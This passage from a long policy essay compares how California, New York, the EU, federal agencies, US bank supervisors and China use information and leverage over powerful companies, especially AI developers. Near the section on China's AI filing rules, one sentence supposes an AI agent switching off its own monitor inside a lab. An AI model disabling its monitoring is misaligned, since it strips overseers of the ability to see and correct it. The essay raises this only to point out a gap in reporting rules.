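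The Commission could fine the same company up to $1.2 billion. A 5% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $60 million, not counting what the company would lose if the Commission took a model off the market. European officials therefore have far more leverage than California's, at least in theory.

SB 53's cap doesn't limit California's other powers, and companies have more reason to worry about the attorney general's general powers than about SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can impose up to $2,500 for each violation, and California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled. If a company misled a million users, the penalty could in theory reach $2.5 billion, although a judge could set a much lower figure.

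California can also pass what it learns to the federal government, which has more power. SB 53 lets state officials share incident reports after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but it doesn't limit what federal officials then do with them. A developer might report a flaw to avoid a $1 million penalty for hiding it, then face an export order because California told the Commerce Department. A company's lawyers would surely consider this risk, though there is no evidence that it has happened.

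The choice of who receives the reports also affects who gains power. In California, most of the information goes to the governor's side of the government, because the governor appoints the director of the emergency office. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately, decides whether to sue. An attorney general may still have political motives, since many later run for governor.

New York concentrates more power in a single office. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the DFS office administers the act, enforces some of its provisions and can approve federal standards as a substitute for the state's own incident rules. As administrator, it will also write rules and receive the reports. The governor chooses the head of DFS, subject to the state senate's approval. However, the fines are small, and the attorney general can also enforce some duties.

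Companies sometimes challenge a law before a state enforces it. Simpson describes in *xAI v. Bonta* how Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late 2025 to stop California from enforcing a different law, on disclosing training data, and sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026. Those laws and xAI's objections to them are public. A company would have a much harder time challenging a government demand sent in a private letter.

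#### The Commission as regulator and politician

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but it is also a political body. It proposes EU laws and negotiates trade deals, and national governments choose its members, subject to the European Parliament's approval. The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency.

The European Commission negotiates over tariffs and also decides whether to fine OpenAI, which creates a risk of favours and threats that have little to do with safety. In August 2025, for example, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission could go easy on an American developer to get a better trade deal, or penalise one to improve its negotiating position.

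The Act limits this in several ways. Before the Commission fines a company, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it tests a model, and an independent scientific panel can warn the office about risks. Customers who build products on a model can also complain, so the Commission would find it hard to pretend it didn't know about a problem.

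The Commission can also negotiate. Under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting that it fix a systemic risk. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June export order in a similar way, but got no formal decision closing the matter. By the reasoning in the toy model of bargaining, a company will concede more for a promise that ends the threat, so this procedure might increase the Commission's leverage while also making the process fairer.

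The EU's courts can take years to decide a case. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominance in computer chips, and a court did not annul the fine until 2022. Judges can suspend a decision while they consider it, but the company must show that the case is urgent and that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm.

The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December 2026. Even a straightforward case needs time for document requests, preliminary findings and a response, so its early conduct is weak evidence of how it will treat a company that resists.

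### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws by replacing them with a federal rule or simply forbidding them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. National Law Review notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so states could still pass and enforce their own AI laws.

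The bills in Congress could do much more. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft House bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

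House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

By September, senators were negotiating a tougher draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The two bills were among dozens on AI before Congress, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

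Supporters say that one national rule would spare companies from conflicting demands. This is a good argument in general, because a company can't train a separate model for each of 50 states. It is weaker for existing reporting laws, because a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both California's ordinary deadline and New York's, and most of the extra cost is lawyers' time. The conflict would become serious if, for example, one state required companies to keep detailed records of what users asked and another required them to delete those records.

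Supporters can also say that states lack the skills for this work. An emergency office that mostly deals with wildfires probably has few people who can judge whether an AI agent's deception is dangerous, while the NSA and CAISI do have such people. But a state can hire experts or ask federal testers for help, and noticing that a company broke its own published safety framework takes less expertise.

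The objection most relevant to concentrated power is that federal officials could become the only recipients of safety information. If Congress froze SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers would no longer have to report incidents to California or New York. They might report only to an agency under the president, who can fire the FTC's commissioners at will and whose officials already review models under an unpublished framework. A second recipient could at least notice if a serious report led to no action, or if a trivial one led to an order against a company the president dislikes.

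The Senate proposal strengthens this worry because it would let federal officials block a model while removing state oversight. Its supporters could reply that a statute would define when officials may block a model, which nothing clearly did when Commerce acted against Fable 5 in June. That would be an improvement if Congress set narrow grounds and gave companies a quick hearing. But if Congress wrote "unsafe" and let the executive decide what it meant, the federal government would have more leverage, with less outside oversight.

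A federal law could also reduce duplicate reporting without blocking state laws. California's emergency office can already designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as SB 53. Developers could then follow the federal rule instead, even if it didn't require them to report to California. Breaking the federal rule would also violate California law, so the state's attorney general could still sue, but might lack the information to know when to do so. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to send the same report to federal and state officials.

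The state laws already made some exceptions for the federal government. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a Pentagon contract with tight secrecy terms might let a developer withhold some incidents from the state. Risks from lawful federal activity also don't count as catastrophic risks. Even without a new law, then, it could happen that only the federal executive knew about an incident involving military use of a model.

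The reach of pre-emption would depend on its wording. A ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" would probably block SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It might spare Bonta's lawsuit, because the Unfair Competition Law covers all businesses. But OpenAI's lawyers would surely argue that suing over how a company tests its models targets AI development.

According to Barmann, a comprehensive federal bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending in Congress in mid-November. SB 53 remains in force for now. New York's 72-hour rule is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, when California's emergency office also becomes responsible for its first annual report on incidents.

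## What bank supervisors do with confidential information

Officials in California and Brussels have not had AI companies' safety reports long enough for anyone to know how they will use them. American bank supervisors have a much longer record. For more than 160 years, federal examiners have had information about banks that customers and investors lack, and they can seriously harm a bank. Some officials have allegedly used this leverage against people whose politics or businesses they disliked, and others have done too little about dangerous problems they knew of.

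### How an examination works

Three federal agencies share bank supervision with the states. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays customers when an insured bank fails, each supervise some of the banks that states license.

Supervisors assign a large bank its own team of examiners. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 account of its methods, the examiners meet the bank's managers regularly, read the managers' internal reports and review particular subjects in depth. Unlike the FTC, they don't have to identify suspicious conduct first.

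Examiners use a system called CAMELS to grade each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash) and sensitivity to market changes. If examiners find a problem, they send the bank a private finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, they can ask it to sign a private agreement, and then seek a public order and fines. The early steps are informal, but American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that they often work as mandates.

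The grades, findings and letters are confidential supervisory information. According to the OCC (2026), a bank generally needs the agency's permission to disclose them, and the current rules suggest that people who disclose them without permission could face criminal penalties. So a bank that thinks its examiner is treating it unfairly can't simply send the letters to a newspaper.

There are good reasons for the secrecy. If customers learned that examiners had rated their bank a 4, many would withdraw their money, and the disclosure itself might cause the bank to fail. Without secrecy, banks would also tell examiners less, and examiners might soften their criticism.

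But the secrecy also protects the examiners. The OCC says its rules hinder accountability because the public can't see how it supervises banks. In August 2026 it proposed letting banks share confidential information without permission in six situations, such as merger talks or the hiring of a senior executive. It also proposed removing the reference to criminal penalties and ending the heightened secrecy after 25 years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Disclosure after that long would help historians more than a bank with an abusive examiner. Dailey reports for Bank Director that Senator Bill Hagerty has urged regulators to let banks share this information confidentially with members of Congress, which could help a bank while its dispute with an examiner still mattered.

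### Why banks seldom fight

A bank that disagrees with its examiners can appeal within the agency. In 2024 the OCC supervised 1,040 institutions and received 11 appeals, according to its *Bank Appeals Process* (2026). The OCC's ombudsman, who hears appeals independently of the examiners, apparently ruled for the examiners in ten cases and partly for each side in the other.

The OCC admits these numbers are hard to interpret. Banks and examiners may be settling most disagreements by talking, but the agency also worries that banks expect an unfair hearing or fear damaging their relationship with their regulator. A bank normally has to comply with a finding while appealing it. Congress has required safeguards against retaliation since 1994, so the ombudsman asks the bank whether it has faced any 60 days after the decision, and again 60 days after its next examination.

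Even a small perceived risk of retaliation can deter a bank from appealing a finding. Suppose obeying the finding would cost the bank $2 million and an appeal has a 50% chance of success, so appealing is worth $1 million on average. If the bank sees a 5% chance that appealing would lead annoyed officials to block a merger worth $30 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million. So the bank obeys, even though it had an even chance of winning and officials probably would not have retaliated.

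Going to court is even less attractive. A lawsuit could reveal the bad grade the bank wants to contest, and depositors could leave long before a judge ruled. The bank may also need the same agency's approval for its next merger or branch. OpenAI was in a similar position in June 2026, when it accepted a delay it disliked from a government whose cooperation it would need again.

### Operation Choke Point

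In 2013 the Justice Department began an investigation called Operation Choke Point. Fraudsters need a bank to take money from consumers' accounts, so prosecutors pursued banks that processed payments for suspicious merchants. In 2014 a North Carolina bank agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle one such case.

The FDIC had also published a list of merchants it associated with high risk, which included lawful sellers of ammunition and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks were dropping them to avoid trouble with examiners. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

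President Trump's August 2025 executive order on banking, quoted by the FDIC (2026), calls Choke Point a "well-documented and systemic" way of pushing banks to avoid lawful customers. A House committee's staff reached a similar conclusion in 2014. Both accounts come from political opponents of the Obama administration, which ran the operation. The FDIC's inspector general reported in 2015 that the agency had played only a small part in Choke Point, but that its staff had sometimes discouraged banks from doing business with payday lenders.

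There is therefore fairly good evidence that officials informally pressured some lawful businesses, but weaker evidence that they ran a coordinated political campaign. Most of the relevant conversations were confidential, so it is hard to be more precise. A payday lender that lost its account could not easily find out whether an examiner had said anything to the bank, or whether the bank had decided on its own that payday lending was more trouble than it was worth.

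### NRA v. Vullo and the law of jawboning

Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on a private party, backed by an open or implied threat. The leading modern case on it involves DFS, the New York department that will run the RAISE Act's reporting system.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, offered its members insurance underwritten by Lloyd's of London and other companies. Some of these policies broke New York law, for instance by covering intentional crimes. The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) gives the NRA's account of what followed. In February 2018 Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, met Lloyd's executives and told them about violations in the market, many of which had nothing to do with the NRA. She said she would be less interested in pursuing the unrelated violations if Lloyd's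 stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA in May and later paid a $5 million fine.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. It relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent a distributor lists of objectionable books. The commission mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and thanked him in advance for cooperating. It could not punish anyone itself, but a police officer visited the distributor, who stopped selling the books.

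Under the Court's test, someone who sues must plausibly claim that an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress their speech. Courts usually consider four things:

1. the official's choice of words and tone
2. whether the official has regulatory power over the person who received the message
3. whether that person took it as a threat
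4. whether the official mentioned bad consequences

None of these is decisive. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to stress that they are only "guideposts", according to SCOTUSblog. The Court also agreed with the federal government's lawyers that, under the Constitution, an offer of "comply and I'll look the other way" is no different from a threat to prosecute. Although some of the insurance was illegal, Vullo could not use enforcement to make insurers punish the NRA for its views. She could still enforce the law and criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked.

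This ruling fits the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic quite well. Hegseth, like Vullo, targeted a critic's business partners, and a contractor that depended on the Pentagon had good reason to read his post as a threat. The ruling would also bar DFS from offering to ignore an AI developer's late safety report if the developer stopped criticising the governor.

It has two large gaps, though. It covers only pressure aimed at speech, so it would do little for a developer if officials used the late report to get a cheap contract for the state. It also doesn't guarantee a remedy. In 2025, seven years after the NRA sued Vullo, an appeals court dismissed the claims against her under qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

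Secrecy can also hide the evidence such a case needs. The NRA says the chairman of Lockton, which administered its insurance, phoned in distress to explain that his company was cutting ties because it feared losing its New York licence. If a bank examiner had made the same threat in a confidential letter, the bank would have needed the agency's permission to show the letter to the customer it was dropping.

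### The end of reputation risk

Vullo's letters used the term "reputation risk", meaning the danger that bad publicity would hurt a bank. Bank examiners had routinely considered this risk since the 1990s. Critics said the concept gave officials an excuse for "debanking", in which banks close or refuse accounts because of customers' politics or line of business.

In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC banned their own staff from criticising a bank over reputation risk, even in conversation, or encouraging it to drop a customer because of the customer's political or religious views. Staff also may not use money-laundering rules as a pretext for doing so. The rule took effect in June. The Federal Reserve had proposed similar limits in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

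The agencies' best argument is that reputation risk didn't help them do their job. The OCC found that neither its reputation ratings nor its findings about reputation helped predict which banks would fail once it accounted for CAMELS grades. The agencies also said they had never managed to explain clearly how a bank should measure this risk, which left a lot of room for examiners' personal opinions.

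Opponents replied that losing the public's trust can destroy a bank, and cited the failures of spring 2023. The agencies answered convincingly that depositors fled those banks because they doubted the banks' finances, which examiners may still criticise. Other opponents said that reputation risk let examiners step in early against predatory or discriminatory practices. The agencies pointed out that the laws against such practices still apply, but this doesn't help much against practices that are harmful but legal. The OCC's statistics don't settle this point, because a bank can treat its customers badly for years without failing.

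Some commenters also said the agencies had shown too little evidence that debanking had happened. The agencies replied that the potential for misuse was reason enough. The argument that government leverage over AI developers concentrates power also rests on potential misuse, which is a reasonable basis when the power has little proven benefit. The argument would be weaker against collecting AI safety information, which government testers have already used to help companies fix flaws.

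The change reduced officials' leverage in one way, but Trump's order also told regulators to find banks that had dropped customers for political reasons and take action against them, with fines if appropriate. A bank that once worried about keeping a controversial customer may now worry about closing the account.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had the opposite problem. It had plenty of information and leverage but used them too slowly.

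Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed it that morning.

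After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review that drew on supervisory records it would normally have kept secret. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

| Date | What supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Sent six findings on liquidity, but kept the liquidity rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Sent three findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
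| From July 2022 | The bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests |
| August 2022 | Made the first downgrade since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Told the bank that its interest-rate models were unreliable |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting an agreement to make the bank fix its problems |

Supervisors spent more than seven months on that agreement. The bank failed before they delivered it, sixteen months after the first liquidity findings. The Federal Reserve found no unethical behaviour. It blamed a culture in which supervisors sought consensus and ever more evidence, and a policy shift after 2018 that put pressure on staff to reduce the burden on banks. In 2021, for example, examiners told the bank to expect an agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

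Michael Barr, who commissioned the review, was a Biden appointee, and the policy shift happened under his Trump-appointed predecessor, so he had some reason to favour this explanation. But the review also criticises failures that continued after he took over in July 2022. The GAO, Congress's audit office, gives a less political explanation, which is that the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked measurable criteria for when examiners should move from a private finding to an enforcement action.

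A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) said that supervision had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners needed to focus on core financial risks, not just be tougher. The findings give his view some support. Only seven of the 31 were directly about liquidity or interest rates, which brought the bank down, while at least a dozen concerned computer systems and data security.

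The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different reforms. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC mostly acted on the second explanation. Their new rule, in force since 2 November, directs examiners to put financial risks ahead of policies and paperwork. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that a practice now counts as "unsafe or unsound" only if it departs from prudent standards and has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

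A higher standard of proof should make arbitrary findings rarer. But Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were already waiting for more evidence, and a higher standard could make future examiners wait longer.

The secrecy helped hide the delay. Depositors didn't know about the 31 findings, so they couldn't ask why nobody was enforcing them. Publishing the findings might have caused the run earlier, so secrecy was not obviously a mistake. But the public could judge the supervisors only after the bank had failed.

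### When examiners take turns

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues 2013, published in final form in 2014) uses an unusually good method to measure how much it matters which official holds the information.

State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-licensed banks, using the same rules and the same CAMELS scale, on a schedule set in advance. Because the schedule doesn't depend on how a bank is doing, a consistent difference between the state and federal grades probably comes from the examiners. Comparing one set of banks under state supervisors with another under federal supervisors would be misleading, because one group might have healthier banks.

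American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes a study of examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which examiners visited every 12 or 18 months. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

Agarwal and colleagues found that banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns under federal examiners than under state ones. Whether borrowers repaid presumably didn't depend on who was examining the bank, so banks were probably admitting to losses that state examiners had let them play down.

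Banks that state examiners had treated especially leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the tougher federal examiners were often right. Their toughness alone wouldn't show this, since they might just have been punishing sound banks.

In 2012, Agarwal and colleagues thought that industry capture could account for some of the leniency. By 2013, they attributed the leniency to state officials' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the theory that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Officials can apparently be too lenient for decent reasons, such as not wanting a town to lose its main lender.

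The study shows that officials with the same information and rules can reach quite different decisions. It provides little evidence about giant banks, though, and Silicon Valley Bank's federal supervisors were not tough.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have much the same reasons as banks to give in quietly. They too deal with the same officials repeatedly, need things from them, and could lose customers by making a dispute public. So a lack of lawsuits over AI safety reviews would be poor evidence that officials were behaving well. Officials could also delay as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, reading alarming reports about a model for a year and continuing to ask for more tests before acting.

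The rotation study suggests that state and federal officials may judge the same AI incident differently, though not necessarily in the same direction as with banks. California has strong economic reasons to be lenient with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco, yet its attorney general has sued OpenAI.

Banking also differs from AI development in having deposit insurance. The deposit insurance fund pays when an insured bank fails, so the government has a direct reason to inspect banks, and banks accept inspection partly because they benefit from the insurance. AI developers get no comparable guarantee, and no fund exists to compensate the people a model might harm.

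The case for secrecy also differs. A bank's bad grade can cause a run at any time, but a description of a flaw in a model's safeguards is dangerous mainly until the company fixes it. Officials could therefore often publish AI findings within months, whereas the OCC is proposing 25 years for bank information.

Bank supervisors also have agreed measures, such as capital and cash, and banks fail often enough for supervisors to check their judgements later. The OCC learned this way that its reputation ratings were useless. Experts still disagree about how to measure the danger of an AI model, and catastrophes are too rare to test predictions. This makes it easier for an official with a political motive to use a vague danger as a pretext, and it leaves an honest official with less evidence to defend a justified order.

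There are also thousands of banks but only a few frontier developers. The Federal Reserve could see that 31 findings was a lot because it had similar banks for comparison. An official overseeing AI has hardly any similar developers to compare, and a president can know every frontier developer's chief executive by name. Banks also usually have several supervisors, whereas the federal officials who review unreleased AI models all answer to the president, and state officials see much less.

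Short of closing a bank, examiners can send it a private finding, lower its grade, negotiate an agreement or seek a public order, though they were slow to use these options in 2023. US officials had no such established series of steps to follow when they acted against Fable 5 in June 2026.

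## State power over AI companies in China

An American bank that objects to its examiner's decision has poor options, but it can go to an independent court or complain to Congress. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and the legislature as well as the regulators. Chinese officials also have more ways to pressure an AI company than American officials do.

### Filing a model with the internet regulator

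The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and is also the office of a Communist Party commission. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to assess a public AI service's safety and file the service with the regulator if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a description that covers nearly any chatbot.

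Companies file twice, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The first filing, which covers the algorithm, is due within ten working days of launch, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau. The company describes the algorithm and its purpose, explains how it manages safety, and attaches its own safety assessment and a text for publication.

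The second filing covers the generative model. It goes to the CAC's provincial office and then to Beijing, which publishes a filing number if it accepts the model. Companies generally wait for acceptance before opening a model to the public, so the filing works much like a licence. An app that only calls another developer's filed model needs a lighter local registration.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, states that a company should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions but answer all others, which discourages companies from avoiding risk by making it refuse everything.

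Chinese officials can inspect a service and make the company explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation. In September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot AI over suspected transfers of users' queries involving Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

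The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If an AI agent inside a Chinese lab switched off its own monitor, these measures would not require the company to report it. Californian legislators tried to close a similar gap in their own state's law.

The register has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, plus 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filing hasn't stopped companies from launching products. But the totals don't show which models officials rejected or companies changed to get through, so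 they are a poor measure of how much the process restrains companies.

### Golden shares and Party committees

A "golden share" gives a state body special rights in a company through a stake of about 1%, which would normally be too small to bring influence. In the Global Finance article *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, law professor Angela Zhang says such stakes in ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and Sina, which runs the social network Weibo, let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and have a more direct say over content.

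On 4 January 2023, an arm of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary whose media businesses include the video site Youku. That day, the subsidiary appointed a director with the same name as a CAC official, according to The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent*. Because the subsidiary is a media business, the stake mainly gave officials influence over what people watch and read, and did not obviously give them control of Alibaba's AI research.

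The Party also operates inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to support the activities of Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for an organisation wherever at least three Party members work. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. The committee's formal role is vaguer in private companies, where founders usually still run the business. But it gives officials a permanent channel into the company, and outsiders can rarely tell how they use it.

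### People, technology and deals

Since early 2026 the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, InternetUA reports, citing Bloomberg. By September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for a short trip. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, but official rules have allowed similar restrictions since 15 September. Officials can stop citizens from leaving if the trip threatens industrial or technological security, according to IANS's *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’* (2026). They can also stop people who have violated technology export controls, according to RYT9's *จีนคุมเข้มเข้า-ออกประเทศ*.

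These powers affect people more personally than a fine on their employer does. An executive who might accept a loss for the company may be much less willing to risk a child's place at a foreign university.

The government tightened travel restrictions partly because of Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China. In summer 2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they banned the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus said it was independent again (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July (Cheng, 2026, *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*).

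On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on AI models that were trained using at least 10^26 operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), or rank among the world's ten most capable. The proposal exempts technology that is already public. 荣 notes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but would be exempt because anyone can download it, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds 2 trillion parameters and would not be exempt because it is closed.

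The proposal would also leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. It targets transfers of the technology itself, such as installing an unpublished model on servers abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In this respect it is narrower than the US export order against Fable 5, which in practice also covered remote use. Chinese companies also got to see the thresholds and comment on them first, but they had to comply with a temporary registration requirement immediately. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

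### Ant Group and Alibaba

Officials used this kind of power on two very large companies, the e-commerce company Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. Jack Ma founded Alibaba and controlled Ant. In autumn 2020, Ant was about to raise roughly $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history.

In a speech on 24 October, Ma accused Chinese regulators of stifling innovation and banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's top executives, and officials published draft rules that would hurt Ant's lending business. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale and Ant also halted the Hong Kong part. The Wall Street Journal later reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision. Ma disappeared from public view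 for almost three months. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) states that he was detained, but public reporting did not establish this.

In December 2020 the competition authority opened an investigation of Alibaba. In April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for making merchants choose between selling on Alibaba and on rival platforms. Officials also made Ant reorganise as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision.

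Both interventions responded to real problems. A merchant who depends on Alibaba's customers can't easily refuse an exclusivity demand, and European competition authorities might well have punished the same practice. Ant arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only around 2% of its lending on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. The draft rules would have made it fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank.

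But the securities regulator had approved the share sale on 21 October, when Ant's lending model was already well known. Ma's speech was the main new event between the approval and the suspension. Regulators had worried about Ant for years, so the speech may have sped up a decision they would have made anyway. Still, they are unlikely to have waited until two days before trading if lending risk had been their only concern.

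Merchants gained some freedom to sell on other platforms, which also helped Alibaba's rivals. Regulators began to supervise Ant more closely, and a firm owned by the city of Hangzhou later took a 10% stake in Ant's consumer-lending company. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Officials curbed some private power, but much of it moved to the state.

The pressure then eased. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan and said they had fixed most of the prominent problems at the large platform companies. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders. By then the government wanted private companies to invest in AI, and Alibaba was developing Qwen, one of China's leading model families. When the government needs a company's technology, it has less reason to cripple the company and more reason to keep its engineers in China.

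Alibaba publicly accepted the fine, thanked the regulators, and never went to court over it. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the Pentagon within days of the formal designation and won an injunction that month.

### Room to bargain

Chinese companies still negotiate with the state. When officials planned to take golden shares in a Tencent subsidiary, Tencent wanted an entity from Shenzhen, its home city, to hold them instead of the Beijing fund that had invested elsewhere, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). Tencent presumably expected an easier relationship with a local government that benefits from its taxes and jobs.

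Companies also influence the rules. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required them to guarantee that training data was accurate. After companies and academics objected, the final version required "effective measures" to improve accuracy and exempted non-public uses. Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, as did a research institute of the police ministry. This could be regulatory capture, since the companies helped write the standard used to assess them, but officials also needed their expertise. Translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts in a competitive industry.

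Companies can bargain with the state only within limits. Tencent could argue about which state body would hold its shares, but people at the company did not expect the state to end its involvement. Manus tried to leave China, but Chinese officials still exercised power over it in Singapore.

### Police cameras, protests and innovation

The best quantitative evidence that a state and its AI companies can strengthen each other comes from a study of facial recognition in China. Beraja and three other economists tested whether AI helps the government prevent unrest and whether government purchases help the companies innovate.

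The researchers found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Police and other public-security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts. The researchers used software registrations to track what each company produced and when.

The economists first asked whether unrest led police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose much less before the unrest.

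Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both the protests and the purchases, so the economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A storm can keep people off the streets, but it doesn't directly make the police buy software. Using a statistical procedure, the economists picked the weather conditions that best predicted unrest, especially thunder on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

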